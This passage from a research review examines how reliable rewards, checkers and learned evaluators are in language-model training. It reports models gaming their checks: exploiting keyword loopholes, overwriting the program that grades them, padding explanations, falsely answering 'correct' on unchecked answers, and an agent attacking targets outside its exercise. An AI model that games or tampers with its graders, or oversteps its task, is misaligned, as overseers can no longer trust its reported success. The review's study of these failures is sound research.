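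Some models tolerate a lot of random error. Lv and colleagues reversed the reward on 40% of the training questions, which makes J only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without errors. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when they reversed only 30%. In another study, reversing just 10% of the rewards for individual responses lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

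The benchmark may also make noise look less harmful than it is. A related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved by 21.4 points on the same benchmark when trained with completely random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. It could complete the text of more than half of the benchmark's problems when given only the first part, so its training data probably included them. Of the survey's 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

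A systematic error in a checker depends on something in the response, such as its format or a particular word, so the model can learn to cause it or avoid it. Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python". The model's final success rate was 0.6%, compared to 85.6% with a correct checker. When the loophole was the opening word "Certainly", the success rate stalled at 64.3%. The model didn't exploit a loophole that worked only half the time, because the reward for doing so was too small. The damage also depended on how often the model used the word before training, since it can't learn to repeat something it never tries.

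A systematic error can also be harmless to the model's real performance. In one study, weak tests for MBPP raised the model's score in training by 8.4 points but changed its score on a separate, stricter test by only 0.2. The model did not learn to produce more of the incorrect programs that the weak tests missed.

An auditor who knows only a checker's overall error rate therefore can't tell whether the checker is safe to use in training. A checker that wrongly accepts one response in a thousand could be worse than one that errs randomly on one in ten, if the wrongly accepted response contains a word that always fools the checker. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both kinds of mistake on the model's own responses at the beginning and end of training. No method in their survey has been shown to handle random errors, systematic errors and deliberate exploitation together. Cai and colleagues'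 correction, for example, has not been tested against a loophole that the model can learn to use.

### Learning from failures and certificates

With a one-sided check, developers can train on only the responses it rejects. Xu and colleagues make rejected responses less likely but do not directly reward accepted ones, which may still be wrong. They reduce the penalty when few responses to the same problem pass, and skip the problem when none do, because the model then has no promising alternative to move towards.

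They measured the share of problems a model solved at least once in 16 attempts. On average across the five sets of problems in the table, Qwen3-4B solved 46.9% before training, 48.9% after ordinary training with the same checks, and 52.9% with their method. The results for a model twice as large were similar, although ordinary training was slightly better than their method on the mathematics problems.

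Another option is to reward certificates, meaning evidence that a program can check. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked models whether a short Python function was correct. A model that answers "buggy" can give an input on which the function fails, and a program can confirm the failure, but no single input can confirm the answer "correct". One function was supposed to return a term of an arithmetic progression but subtracted 2 where it should have subtracted 1. With a first term of 1 and steps of 2, it returned 7 for the fifth term instead of 9.

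Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for answering "correct", and a checker never examines that answer. It also gets 1 for answering "buggy", but only if its input works, which happened 73.5% of the time for one model before training. On a buggy function, an honest answer earns 0.735 on average and a false "correct" earns 1, so training teaches the model to give the false answer. Raising the reward for a working input to 1.5 brings the honest average to 1.10, which is more than the false answer earns.

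In their experiments, no run collapsed if the honest average started above the reward for bluffing, though some dipped at first. Too high an honest average caused the opposite problem. When it was three times the reward for bluffing, both coding models called about half of the correct functions buggy. The models were small, and the researchers deliberately left the answer "correct" unchecked to represent bugs that ordinary tests miss.

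Bottman and Oblomkov also used simple logic puzzles in which a checker could confirm both a "yes" and a "no", as with LEDA's test for crossing lines. The certificate for a "yes" is a proof that the conclusion follows from the rules, and the certificate for a "no" is a complete list of everything that does follow. When they rewarded only answers with a valid certificate, the models gave the honest answer on 90% to 99.5% of the puzzles where the conclusion did not follow.

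### What a check on the output cannot cover

A check on the output does not cover what the model did to produce it. A coding agent can fix a bug and pass every test while also deleting a file or sending private data elsewhere. In the British AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the task. Checking only whether Astra completed the exercise would not have revealed these attacks. The auditor needs a record of the agent's actions, or a restricted environment that prevents harmful ones.

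When success can be checked, a model may learn to change the checker instead of solving the problem. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a small model could overwrite the program that graded its code. It learned to do so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. One precaution is to keep the grader out of the model's reach. In another study, developers made the graders for a set of agent tasks harder to exploit. Successful exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents completed as many tasks as before.

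A certificate also covers only one answer. Correct factors of 8,051 don't show what the same model will do with the next number or with an unrelated request. This limit is acceptable if the user checks every answer and uses the model for nothing else. A hidden trigger phrase can't make a false factorisation pass the multiplication check, but it could still affect anything the check doesn't test.

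If the output is a program, its behaviour on untested inputs also matters. A program could pass every test and then act differently after a certain date. An auditor can look for such a condition in the code of a short program, such as Google's rule for assigning jobs. For a longer program, the developer can try to prove in Lean that it meets a specification for every input, but people still have to decide whether the specification covers everything they care about.

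## How can a learned evaluator be verified?

Multiplying the factors can confirm a factorisation, and a proof kernel can confirm a theorem. But grading an essay or a summary by machine requires a learned evaluator, which itself needs auditing.

### Reward models and LLM judges

A reward model learns from comparisons. People see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, and developers train a language model, modified to output a single number, to predict these choices. If the model gives responses A and B the scores a and b, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers A is

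1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

With scores of 2 and 1, the probability that a person chooses the higher-scored option is 73%, and with scores of 4 and 1 it is 95%. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Training adjusts the weights to make the choices people made more probable.

An LLM judge needs no such training. Its prompt contains the task, the grading criteria and the output to grade. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) show the judge two attempts at a task and ask it to rate each from 1 to 20.

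Both kinds of evaluator can supply the reward in training or pick the best of several outputs from a finished model. Picking well can matter a great deal. Kwok and colleagues pooled the attempts of every system on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents. For 98.9% of the tasks, at least one attempt had succeeded, so an evaluator that always picked a successful attempt when there was one would have reached that score.

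### No answer key

To check whether a learned evaluator grades essays well, an auditor needs essays whose correct grades are known. If an easy procedure could supply those grades, developers would use it instead of the evaluator. A second learned evaluator could supply them, but someone would have to verify it too.

People can grade only a limited number of essays, so the auditor has few human labels to test the judge against. Statistical methods offer limited help. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, combining its verdicts with human labels can at best halve the number of labels needed. Auditors can also create pairs of outputs where they know which is better, or test the judge on a different task with an exact checker. In each case, the auditor must assume that the judge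 will behave similarly on the outputs that nobody can check.

### What does an imperfect score gain?

Suppose a developer samples N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Let P be an output's score and G its true quality, both scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If they are jointly normal with correlation r, then

G = rP + √(1 − r²) Z

where Z is a standard normal variable independent of P. The developer selects on P alone, so the Z of the chosen output still averages zero. The average true quality of the chosen output is therefore

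E[G] = r × E[highest of N scores]

A perfect score (r = 1) gains the whole of the last term, and a score with r = 0.5 gains half of it, whatever N is. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.5, so the perfect score improves quality by about 2.5 standard deviations and the imperfect one by about 1.25. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) proves this result and confirms it in a simulation, where a score with r = 0.5 achieved 50.2% of the perfect score's gain at N = 4,096.

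Sampling more outputs can make up for a weak score, but it takes many more. Choosing the best of 10 outputs with a perfect score gains about 1.54 standard deviations. A score with r = 0.5 needs nearly 600 outputs to gain as much.

The formula is less reliable for real evaluators. In one of Reddy and Karmakar's tests, on short computer programs, an evaluator's scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with true quality, but the programs it chose had only about 32% of the true score of the best available. Some LLM judges had a correlation of only about 0.12, yet achieved 74% when choosing among 32 candidates. These judges gave scores that were bunched together, which lowered the ordinary correlation, but they still tended to rank good candidates at the top. Selection depends only on the order of the scores, so an auditor should measure how well an evaluator ranks outputs, especially the best ones.

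### When more optimisation makes things worse

In the normal model, choosing from more outputs always helps at least a little, but with a real evaluator, true quality can start to fall as the number of outputs grows.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without paying people for every label. They treated a reward model with 6 billion weights as the truth and used its preferences to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimised a language model's outputs against each proxy and scored those outputs with the large model. The proxy's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

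For best-of-N selection, the true score followed

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of outputs has moved from its starting point. For the best of N outputs, the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N. The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and R peaks at d = α/2β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or the best of about 150 outputs. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for N up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula, with the logarithm of d in place of the second d.

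Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better true scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, a common precaution, had the same effect as stopping training early.

Gao and colleagues also show that independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the decline, because if the score were true quality plus such noise, a higher score would always mean higher expected quality. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus noise plus bias, such as a preference for long or flattering answers. Reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias term.

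Rare errors can produce the same rise and fall. Suppose one output in 1,000 is worthless but contains something that makes the judge give it the top score. A group of 10 outputs has only a 1% chance of containing such an output, so the one the judge scores highest is almost always good. The chance is 63% with 1,000 outputs and over 99% with 5,000. A developer selecting from 5,000 outputs therefore nearly always gets a worthless one, although the judge's overall accuracy has not changed.

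Later studies found over-optimisation in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained on medical questions, with a judge scoring its answers against a written list of criteria. On a separate set of health questions, the model's true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

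More human comparisons help only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, argue that the largest achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to that quantity, doubling the gain achieved with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with a larger reward model standing in for people, as in the 2022 study. The formula fitted the peak scores very well (R² = 0.992 for the smallest models). The plain logarithm fitted almost as well (0.990), and under that rule a million comparisons would double the gain. Under either formula, developers can't rely on extra data alone to make heavy optimisation safe.

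A decline isn't inevitable. In a larger version of Reddy and Karmakar's program-writing test, the true score levelled off with a weak evaluator but was still rising at N = 4,096 with a stronger one. Developers can also update the evaluator as the model changes. When Reddy and Karmakar trained a model against a fixed reward model, its true score, measured by running the code, fell by 90%. Repeatedly refitting the reward model on a 10% sample of executed results produced a true score six times as high as with the fixed one.

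### Agreement with people

The most common way to verify an evaluator is to compare its verdicts with human labels. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) did this for 450 attempts by AI agents at everyday tasks on a simulated smartphone. An LLM judge working alone agreed with the labels 72% of the time, but only 53% of the attempts it accepted had succeeded. If this judge had supplied the rewards in training, nearly half of the rewards would have gone to failed attempts.

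A second verifier checked each action that changed something on the phone against a list of correct actions written by human annotators. It used exact matching for items such as contact IDs and an LLM only for free text. It agreed with the labels 98% of the time, and 99% of the attempts it accepted had succeeded. This design relied much less on the LLM's judgment, but people first had to write down the correct actions for every task.

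Human agreement also limits how much an auditor can learn. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that three leading models scored 79 to 81 out of 100 for agreement with human graders on medical and scientific answers. People agree with each other about as well. A judge at that level might be as good as a person or might share people's mistakes, and an auditor can't tell which from the labels.

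Verification also depends on which outputs are sampled. If a flaw appears in one ordinary output in 10,000, a random sample of 450 has about a 4% chance of containing it. Optimisation can make the same flaw common, so it may be better to label the outputs that the evaluator ranks highest. In Reddy and Karmakar's program-writing tests, 300 labels chosen this way improved the evaluator more than 3,000 random ones did. The advantage disappeared in a test on real Python code, where the evaluator was so weak that its top choices were uninformative.

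### Do more judges help?

If nine judges were each right 70% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. Judges trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so a panel is worth less than its size suggests. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would carry as much information:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

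If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of c, the judges have k / (1 + (k − 1)c) effective votes. Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

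All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The majority was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, but on two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

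The right answer in these tests was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But other tasks give similar results. *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns product descriptions for online shops, reports 2.6 effective votes from 21 judge configurations. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt. The panel still outperformed each of its members.

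*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that the votes of ten judges were so correlated that they were worth only 3.51 independent votes. This correlation can mislead a researcher comparing two systems. In 28% of simulated comparisons, the difference was statistically significant when every vote was treated as independent, but not when each pair of outputs was counted once.

### Altered outputs, hidden answers and internals

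An auditor can sometimes know which of two outputs is better without being able to grade either. Deleting a necessary step from an argument should lower the evaluator's score, and padding the argument with repetition should not raise it. Swapping the order of two responses should not change which one wins. Kwok and colleagues correct for order in some of their comparisons by placing each candidate once first and once second.

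Such tests need no human grades, but they cover only the weaknesses the auditor thinks of. They also don't show how often a model will produce outputs that exploit those weaknesses.

Testing a judge against an exact checker hidden from it gives more detailed evidence. Reddy and Karmakar had LLM judges choose among computer programs without running them, then ran the programs' tests. On one set of problems, a weaker judge's choices achieved 83.5% of the best available true score with 2 candidates, but only 72.9% with 32. A stronger judge's choices fell from 85.5% to 82.1%, a decline small enough to be due to chance. The tests can also be wrong, as with SWE-bench Verified.

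They also tried to correct the weaker judge's scores. They stretched and shifted the scores to match the results of running the programs, but kept the scores in the same order, so the correction could not change which program the judge chose. It reduced the average error by 30%, which an auditor who looked only at average error would have called an improvement. But the judge's scores had been too low on average, so the correction raised most of them, including those of bad programs that the judge already overrated. On the worst of these, the average overestimate grew from 0.52 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1.

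A judge that does well on programs may still do badly on essays, and a hidden checker can't measure that difference.

Reward models and LLM judges are large language models, so an auditor can also examine their internals, with the difficulties described earlier. Kwok and colleagues use a modest form of this. They read the probability that a judge assigns to each possible score and average the scores, weighted by those probabilities. If the judge gives 15 a probability of 60% and 16 a probability of 40%, the result is 15.4. A judge normally reports a single score, and on Terminal-Bench this tied the two attempts in 27% of comparisons. Using 20 probabilities instead of one raised the share of pairs in which the successful attempt scored higher from 73.1% to 77.5%.

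These probabilities show how uncertain a judge is between scores, but not why it gives one score over another. A judge can be confident in a wrong score. If its developers never trained it to reject a particular kind of meaningless answer, the score probabilities for such an answer may look normal.

### Which flaw will a model exploit?

Even a complete list of a judge's flaws would not show which matter in training. A model can learn to exploit a flaw only if it sometimes produces the flawed output and the judge accepts it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiply the rate at which the model produces the output by the rate at which the judge accepts it, and call the product the flaw's exposure.

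Suppose a model writes 256 responses in each training step. It produces one flaw in 2% of responses, and the judge accepts that flaw 60% of the time. It produces another in 0.5% of responses, and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. The expected numbers of rewarded responses per step are

256 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 3.1

256 × 0.005 × 0.9 = 1.2

An auditor who tested only the judge would worry more about the second flaw, but the model initially gets more than twice as many rewards from the first flaw.

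Lyu and colleagues tested this idea on mathematics problems with a hidden exact checker. They used 14 known kinds of empty answer, such as meaningless fragments and bare claims to be correct, and measured how often each of seven judges accepted each kind on 471 problems. The model in training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never gave such answers, so the researchers first trained it on examples that contained them. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares between runs so that how often a kind appeared did not depend on how often judges accepted it.

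In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model learned to exploit a flaw. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure, measured in rewarded responses per step, in all 12 runs. That flaw had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 runs, and was the one the model had produced most often in only 2. The model did not learn to exploit any flaw with an exposure below 1.92 in these runs. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted two flaws, one with the higher exposure and the other with either the higher false-positive rate or the higher frequency. The model exploited the flaw with the higher exposure first in all six.

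A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether the model would exploit it. The model exploited a judge with an accuracy of 0.979 in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited an older version of that judge, with an accuracy of 0.933, in only one. Further training had made the newer judge better at grading ordinary answers but also more likely to accept some empty ones. Huang and colleagues had seen the same reversal with these two judges, and exposure explains it.

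All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The training method, GRPO, samples several responses to each problem and rewards each one relative to the others. On easy problems, the judges accepted most responses, so an accepted empty answer did not stand out. On hard problems, an empty answer might be the only accepted response in its group, and it received about 2.6 times as much weight. This is awkward for developers, because hard problems are often the ones they most want a model to learn from.

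Blocking a known flaw helped only briefly. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected the flaw the model had exploited before. The model found another flaw both times, 10 steps later than it had found the first in one run and 20 steps later in the other. In two more runs, the rule blocked a flaw that the model had not exploited first. Exposure correctly predicted which flaw the model would exploit first in three of these four runs, while the false-positive rate alone did so in none.

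Exposure predicts only the first flaw. Once most responses in a group contain an accepted flaw, the model gains by switching to one that the judge accepts more often. In several runs, a second flaw took over this way, although its exposure before training had been low.

The experiments were limited to a model with 1.5 billion weights, trained for 300 steps on problems with whole-number answers. Before the flaws were planted, the model produced them in 19 of 174,760 responses, which gives an exposure below 0.03 even for a judge that accepts them all. In the main runs, planted answers made up about a quarter of the examples. The two-flaw runs used 3% to 3.8%, which is more realistic but still artificial. A larger model might discover flaws outside the 14 kinds on the list, and the method can't measure the exposure of a flaw nobody has described.

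The result still changes what an audit of an evaluator should cover, because exposure depends on the model as well as the judge. A judge that was safe for training one model may not be safe for the next, so the auditor needs samples from the model about to be trained, and new samples as training changes it.

### Comparing a judge with exact reasons

Exact checkers for mathematics usually check only the final answer. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a setting in which a computer can also check the reasons. A short list of rules decides whether to allow or block an AI agent's action, based on ten features such as the tool, the target and the user's role. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so for each decision the computer can find every set of features that is enough to determine the decision but would not be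 if any feature were removed.

A language model had to explain a decision by naming the features responsible. Each explanation's true score was its F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of the named features that mattered, and recall is how completely the explanation named a sufficient set. An explanation that names all three relevant features and five irrelevant ones has a precision of 3/8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.55.

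Arunkumar and colleagues then degraded the exact verifier in seven ways. One version checked only whether the explanation gave the right decision. Another checked whether the named features were sufficient, and so ignored any irrelevant ones. A third randomly misread which features the explanation named. In a fourth, an LLM judge read the explanation and listed the features.

Before training any model, they gave each verifier pairs of explanations with known faults, such as padding or missing features. They measured its selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. They also recorded whether its scores were too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic). They then trained a model with 4 billion weights against each verifier. The model's true score was 0.731 at the start.

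| Verifier used in training | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 (two runs) |
| Cannot tell some similar features apart | 0.030 | 0.844 and 0.806 (two runs) |
| Misreads 5% of features | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| LLM judge | 0.090 | 0.865 |
| Ignores irrelevant features, rewards recall | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads 15% of features | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 (two runs) |
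| Ignores irrelevant features, rewards sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 (two runs) |
| Misreads 30% of features | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

The LLM judge's selection error was measured in a separate audit on the training problems. The model learned to pad its explanations when trained with the two verifiers that ignored irrelevant features. In the first sufficiency run, the verifier's score on new problems was 0.940, but the true score was 0.667.

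The verifier that checked only the decision had the worst selection error but did less damage than some others. The model already gave the right decision almost every time, so in 137 of the 150 training steps all its responses got the same reward and it learned nothing. Arunkumar and colleagues found that the damage was roughly proportional to the selection error multiplied by the share of steps in which rewards differed. When this product was equal, optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones, probably because an optimistic verifier rewards bad behavior that the model can learn, while a pessimistic one mostly withholds reward from good responses.

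These patterns held only partly with other software and a second model. The sufficiency verifier was still harmful in all ten runs, clearly so in seven, but the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs. None of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for the difference. An auditor could use the method to rank verifiers by risk, but not to predict how much harm one will do.

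The LLM judge did no measurable harm. This is encouraging but narrow evidence, because it comes from a single run in which the judge only had to list the features that an explanation named. The exact program worked out which of them mattered. An evaluator would have to decide far more itself to judge whether an essay's argument is sound.

Even the exact score depended on how people had chosen to combine precision and recall. When the researchers tested the trained models on real access rules from public software projects, the model that had learned to pad got the highest F1, 0.779. It named almost every feature, which gave it a recall of 0.965, enough to outweigh a precision of only 0.702. The computer had correctly worked out which features mattered, so the high score for padding came from the F1 formula.

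## Can a few readable checks replace a learned evaluator?

The computer in the access-rule experiment could score every explanation exactly because someone had already written the rules. Most tasks have no written rules, and writing them by hand is slow. A language model can draft them as short programs, which people can then read, test and correct. A few of these programs can sometimes do much of a learned evaluator's work, but they are less dependable than the published scores suggest.

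### How AutoPyVerifier finds its checks

AutoPyVerifier, the method that produced the three AIME checks in the first example, starts from a language model's outputs, each labelled right or wrong. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka used GPT-4.1's outputs on four benchmarks: 60 answers to AIME problems; 182 programs from LiveCodeBench; 240 conversations from ComplexFuncBench, in which a model handles travel requests by calling functions; and 300 responses from IFBench, which tests whether a model follows instructions about form, such as a required number of paragraphs.

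A second language model reads the task description and some labelled examples, then proposes up to three sets of Python checks. An output normally has to pass every check in a set to be accepted. The system runs each set on all the labelled outputs, gives the set a search score, and picks the highest-scoring set for revision. The language model sees up to ten wrong outputs that this set accepted and ten right ones that it rejected, then criticises the set. In another call, the model writes up to three revised sets by adding, changing or removing checks. The revised sets join the pool, and the cycle runs 20 times.

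The search score is

F1 + α √(log(1 + T) / (1 + t)) − β × (number of checks) + γ × feasibility

- F1 measures how well the set's verdicts match the labels.
- The second term favours neglected sets. T is the number of revisions so far, and t is how many of them started from this set.
- The third term penalises large sets.
- Feasibility is 1 if the set accepts more than half of the right outputs and rejects more than half of the wrong ones. Otherwise it is 0.

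Suppose α, β and γ are all 0.1 and the search has made ten revisions. A set of three checks with an F1 of 0.80, revised once, scores 0.80 + 0.11 − 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.71. A single check with an F1 of 0.70, never revised, scores 0.70 + 0.15 − 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.85, so the search revises the single check next. At the end, the system returns the set with the best F1 and uses size only to choose between sets with similar scores.

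The final sets contained one to six functions, but a function can be long. The IFBench set written by Gemini 3.1 Pro has 32 numbered rules in one function, which the penalty counts as a single check.

### How good are the learned checks?

F1 combines precision and recall, as it did for the explanations of access rules. Here precision is the share of accepted outputs that are right, and recall is the share of right outputs that the set accepts. The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column shows the results when Pezeshkpour and Hruschka applied the final sets, unchanged, to outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

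| Benchmark | Model writing the checks | First set | Final set | Final set, other model's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | GPT-5.4 | 38.8 | 80.1 | 74.8 |
| AIME | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.7 | 62.5 | 77.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-5.4 | 47.4 | 79.6 | 78.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.6 | 64.0 | 58.8 |
| ComplexFuncBench | GPT-5.4 | 30.1 | 85.1 | 49.7 |
| ComplexFuncBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.6 | 96.4 | 74.3 |
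| IFBench | GPT-5.4 | 28.5 | 42.6 | 37.1 |
| IFBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.4 | 81.5 | 79.5 |

Some of these scores are little or no better than a set would get by rejecting every output. The published figures fit an average of two F1 scores, one for recognising right outputs and one for recognising wrong ones, rather than the usual F1, which would be zero for a set that rejects everything. GPT-4.1 solved 22 of the 60 AIME problems, so a set that rejected all 60 answers would get 0 for the right outputs and 77.6 for the wrong ones, which averages 38.8. Three of the five models' first sets scored exactly 38.8. On IFBench, rejecting everything would score 39.5, and GPT-5.4's final set scored 42.6, only 3.1 points higher.

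Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's search also selected its sets using the same outputs on which they report the scores. They tried 27 combinations of α, β and γ and kept the best run, so they compared up to about 1,700 candidate sets on 60 AIME answers, and some of those sets will have fitted the answers partly by luck.

The outputs from the other model are a fairer test, and several sets of checks passed it. GPT-5.4's set for ComplexFuncBench failed, scoring 49.7, the same as its first set. A set that rejected every output would also score 49.7 if only about 3 of the 240 outputs were correct. If that explains the result, the score of 74.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's set depends on those few correct outputs.

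Even this test reused the same problems. The reuse matters most on IFBench, where many rules search the instruction for an exact phrase, such as "in prose format". An instruction that asked for the same thing in different words would not trigger these rules.

### Auditing one learned set

The set with the highest score, 96.4 on ComplexFuncBench, has four checks. The first requires the conversation to end with a message to the user, not another function call. The second requires a successful call to a function that matches keywords in the user's request, such as a flight search for "flight" or a taxi search for "taxi", "cab" or "ride". The third rejects a closing message that contains a phrase such as "please clarify" or "unable to find". The fourth rejects a closing message that comes straight after a function returns an error.

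Suppose a user asks for the cheapest flight from Paris to Rome on 3 May, and the model searches for 3 June. The search succeeds, the model reports a flight, and all four checks pass because none of them tests the date or any other argument in the function call. An invented price would also pass, because the checks don't compare the closing message with the search results.

The checks can also reject correct answers. The second check looks for strings of letters, not whole words, so "cab" matches "cabin". If a taxi function is available, a correct response to a request for a flight in the business cabin will fail unless the model also searches for a taxi. An honest report that the model was unable to find a hotel fails the third check. A model trained to pass that check might learn to hide unsuccessful searches.

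An auditor could find all of these faults by reading the code and fix the "cabin" error in a minute. Checking the dates would take more work, because the program would have to extract them from the request. The score of 96.4 means only that these faults rarely mattered for GPT-4.1's outputs. GPT-4.1 probably failed mostly by giving up or skipping a step, and another model could fail in other ways.

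The verdicts also depend on the language model that extracts the final answer and other fields for the checks. One of the LiveCodeBench checks compares the number of sample tests passed with the total, but the checks are not allowed to run code. Unless another program supplies those numbers, they come from the extracting model, which has read the code but not run it. Users choose this model separately, according to the instructions Pezeshkpour and Hruschka published with their software, so changing it could change the verdicts even if the checks stay the same.

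The AIME set has a similar gap. Its main check needs a reference answer, and Pezeshkpour and Hruschka do not explain where that answer comes from. If the check had used the true answers, it alone should have scored close to 100. The set scored 80.1, so either the reference was sometimes missing or wrong, or the other two checks rejected many right answers.

### What if there are no labels?

The labels for all four benchmarks came from existing evaluators, and a developer who has such an evaluator would normally use it directly. The learned checks can still help a model working on a problem whose answer it can't look up. When GPT-4.1 could run the checks on its drafts, its accuracy rose from 34.7% to 51.7% on IFBench, but only from 61.7% to 63.3% on ComplexFuncBench. These were again the problems the system had learned the checks from.

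Where no evaluator exists, people would have to label the outputs. Labelling a few hundred is feasible, and the search could turn those labels into rules that others can inspect. Nobody knows yet whether this works for tasks like essay writing. After the search, the most common checks were still of format and structure, and these don't measure whether an argument is sound. A developer could use labels from an LLM judge instead, but the search would then favour checks that reproduce the judge's mistakes.

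Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025) evaluate responses without labels in *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had GPT-4o write 52 programs that score a response on criteria such as structure, relevance and readability. To compare two responses, each program votes for the one it scores higher. A statistical method then estimates each program's reliability from how the programs agree with one another, and weights the votes accordingly. These estimates can be wrong if many programs make the same mistake, because the method treats their agreement as a sign of reliability.

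It is easy to score well on several of the programs. One divides the number of different words by the total number of words, so the one-word answer "Yes" gets the maximum score. Another counts list items. The programs for factuality and safety call small neural networks, which nobody can read.

The researchers trained one small reward model on the programs' verdicts and another on an LLM's verdicts. On the JudgeLM dataset, the program-trained model was right 72.8% of the time and the LLM-trained model 82.9%. On a separate benchmark, they scored 66.8% and 95.3% respectively on ordinary chat, and 45.7% and 73.7% on reasoning. The program-trained model did better on difficult chat questions with two of the three training datasets, but in one of those cases the scores were 40.6% and 38.4%, both below the 50% expected from guessing. The programs' great advantage was cost, at about 5 cents for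 a whole dataset compared with $133 to $300 for the LLM.

Programs also avoid some of an LLM judge's biases. Adding unsupported references to a response led Qwen2.5-14B to prefer it in 81.2% of cases, compared with 2.8% for the programs. The programs did worse on gender bias, at 15.5% compared with 4.9% for Qwen2.5-14B. Swapping the order of the two responses left the programs' verdict unchanged 85.9% of the time. That figure should be 100%, because each program scores each response separately. The likely cause is that the published formula counts a tie as a vote for the second response, which a developer could fix with one line of code.

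### Programs for a narrower job

A program that has to judge any response to any question can measure little except style. *Codifying the Judge* (2026), a more recent version of the same approach, expands the criteria to ten and discards programs that resemble earlier ones. Programs do better when each has a narrow job. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026), a language model writes one program for each search topic. The program decides how relevant a document is by matching words, parsing sentences and using statistics about the collection. On three years of a standard test, these programs agreed with trained human assessors about as well as judges based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 did.

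Researchers use such judgments to rank search engines. The programs' rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.87 to 0.94 with the official ones, meaning about 94% to 97% of pairs of search engines came out in the same order. Writing a program cost 17 to 49 cents per topic, and running it cost nothing more. But the people who wrote the documents were not trying to fool these programs, and a page stuffed with the right words might score well.

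What a check examines can matter more than how sophisticated it is. *OpenComputer* (2026) compares two ways of grading AI agents that operate ordinary software. Checks written as fixed program code matched human judgments on 113 of 120 tasks, compared with 95 for an LLM judge. The checks read the exact state of the application, while the judge had to rely on screenshots, which might show only part of a terminal window.

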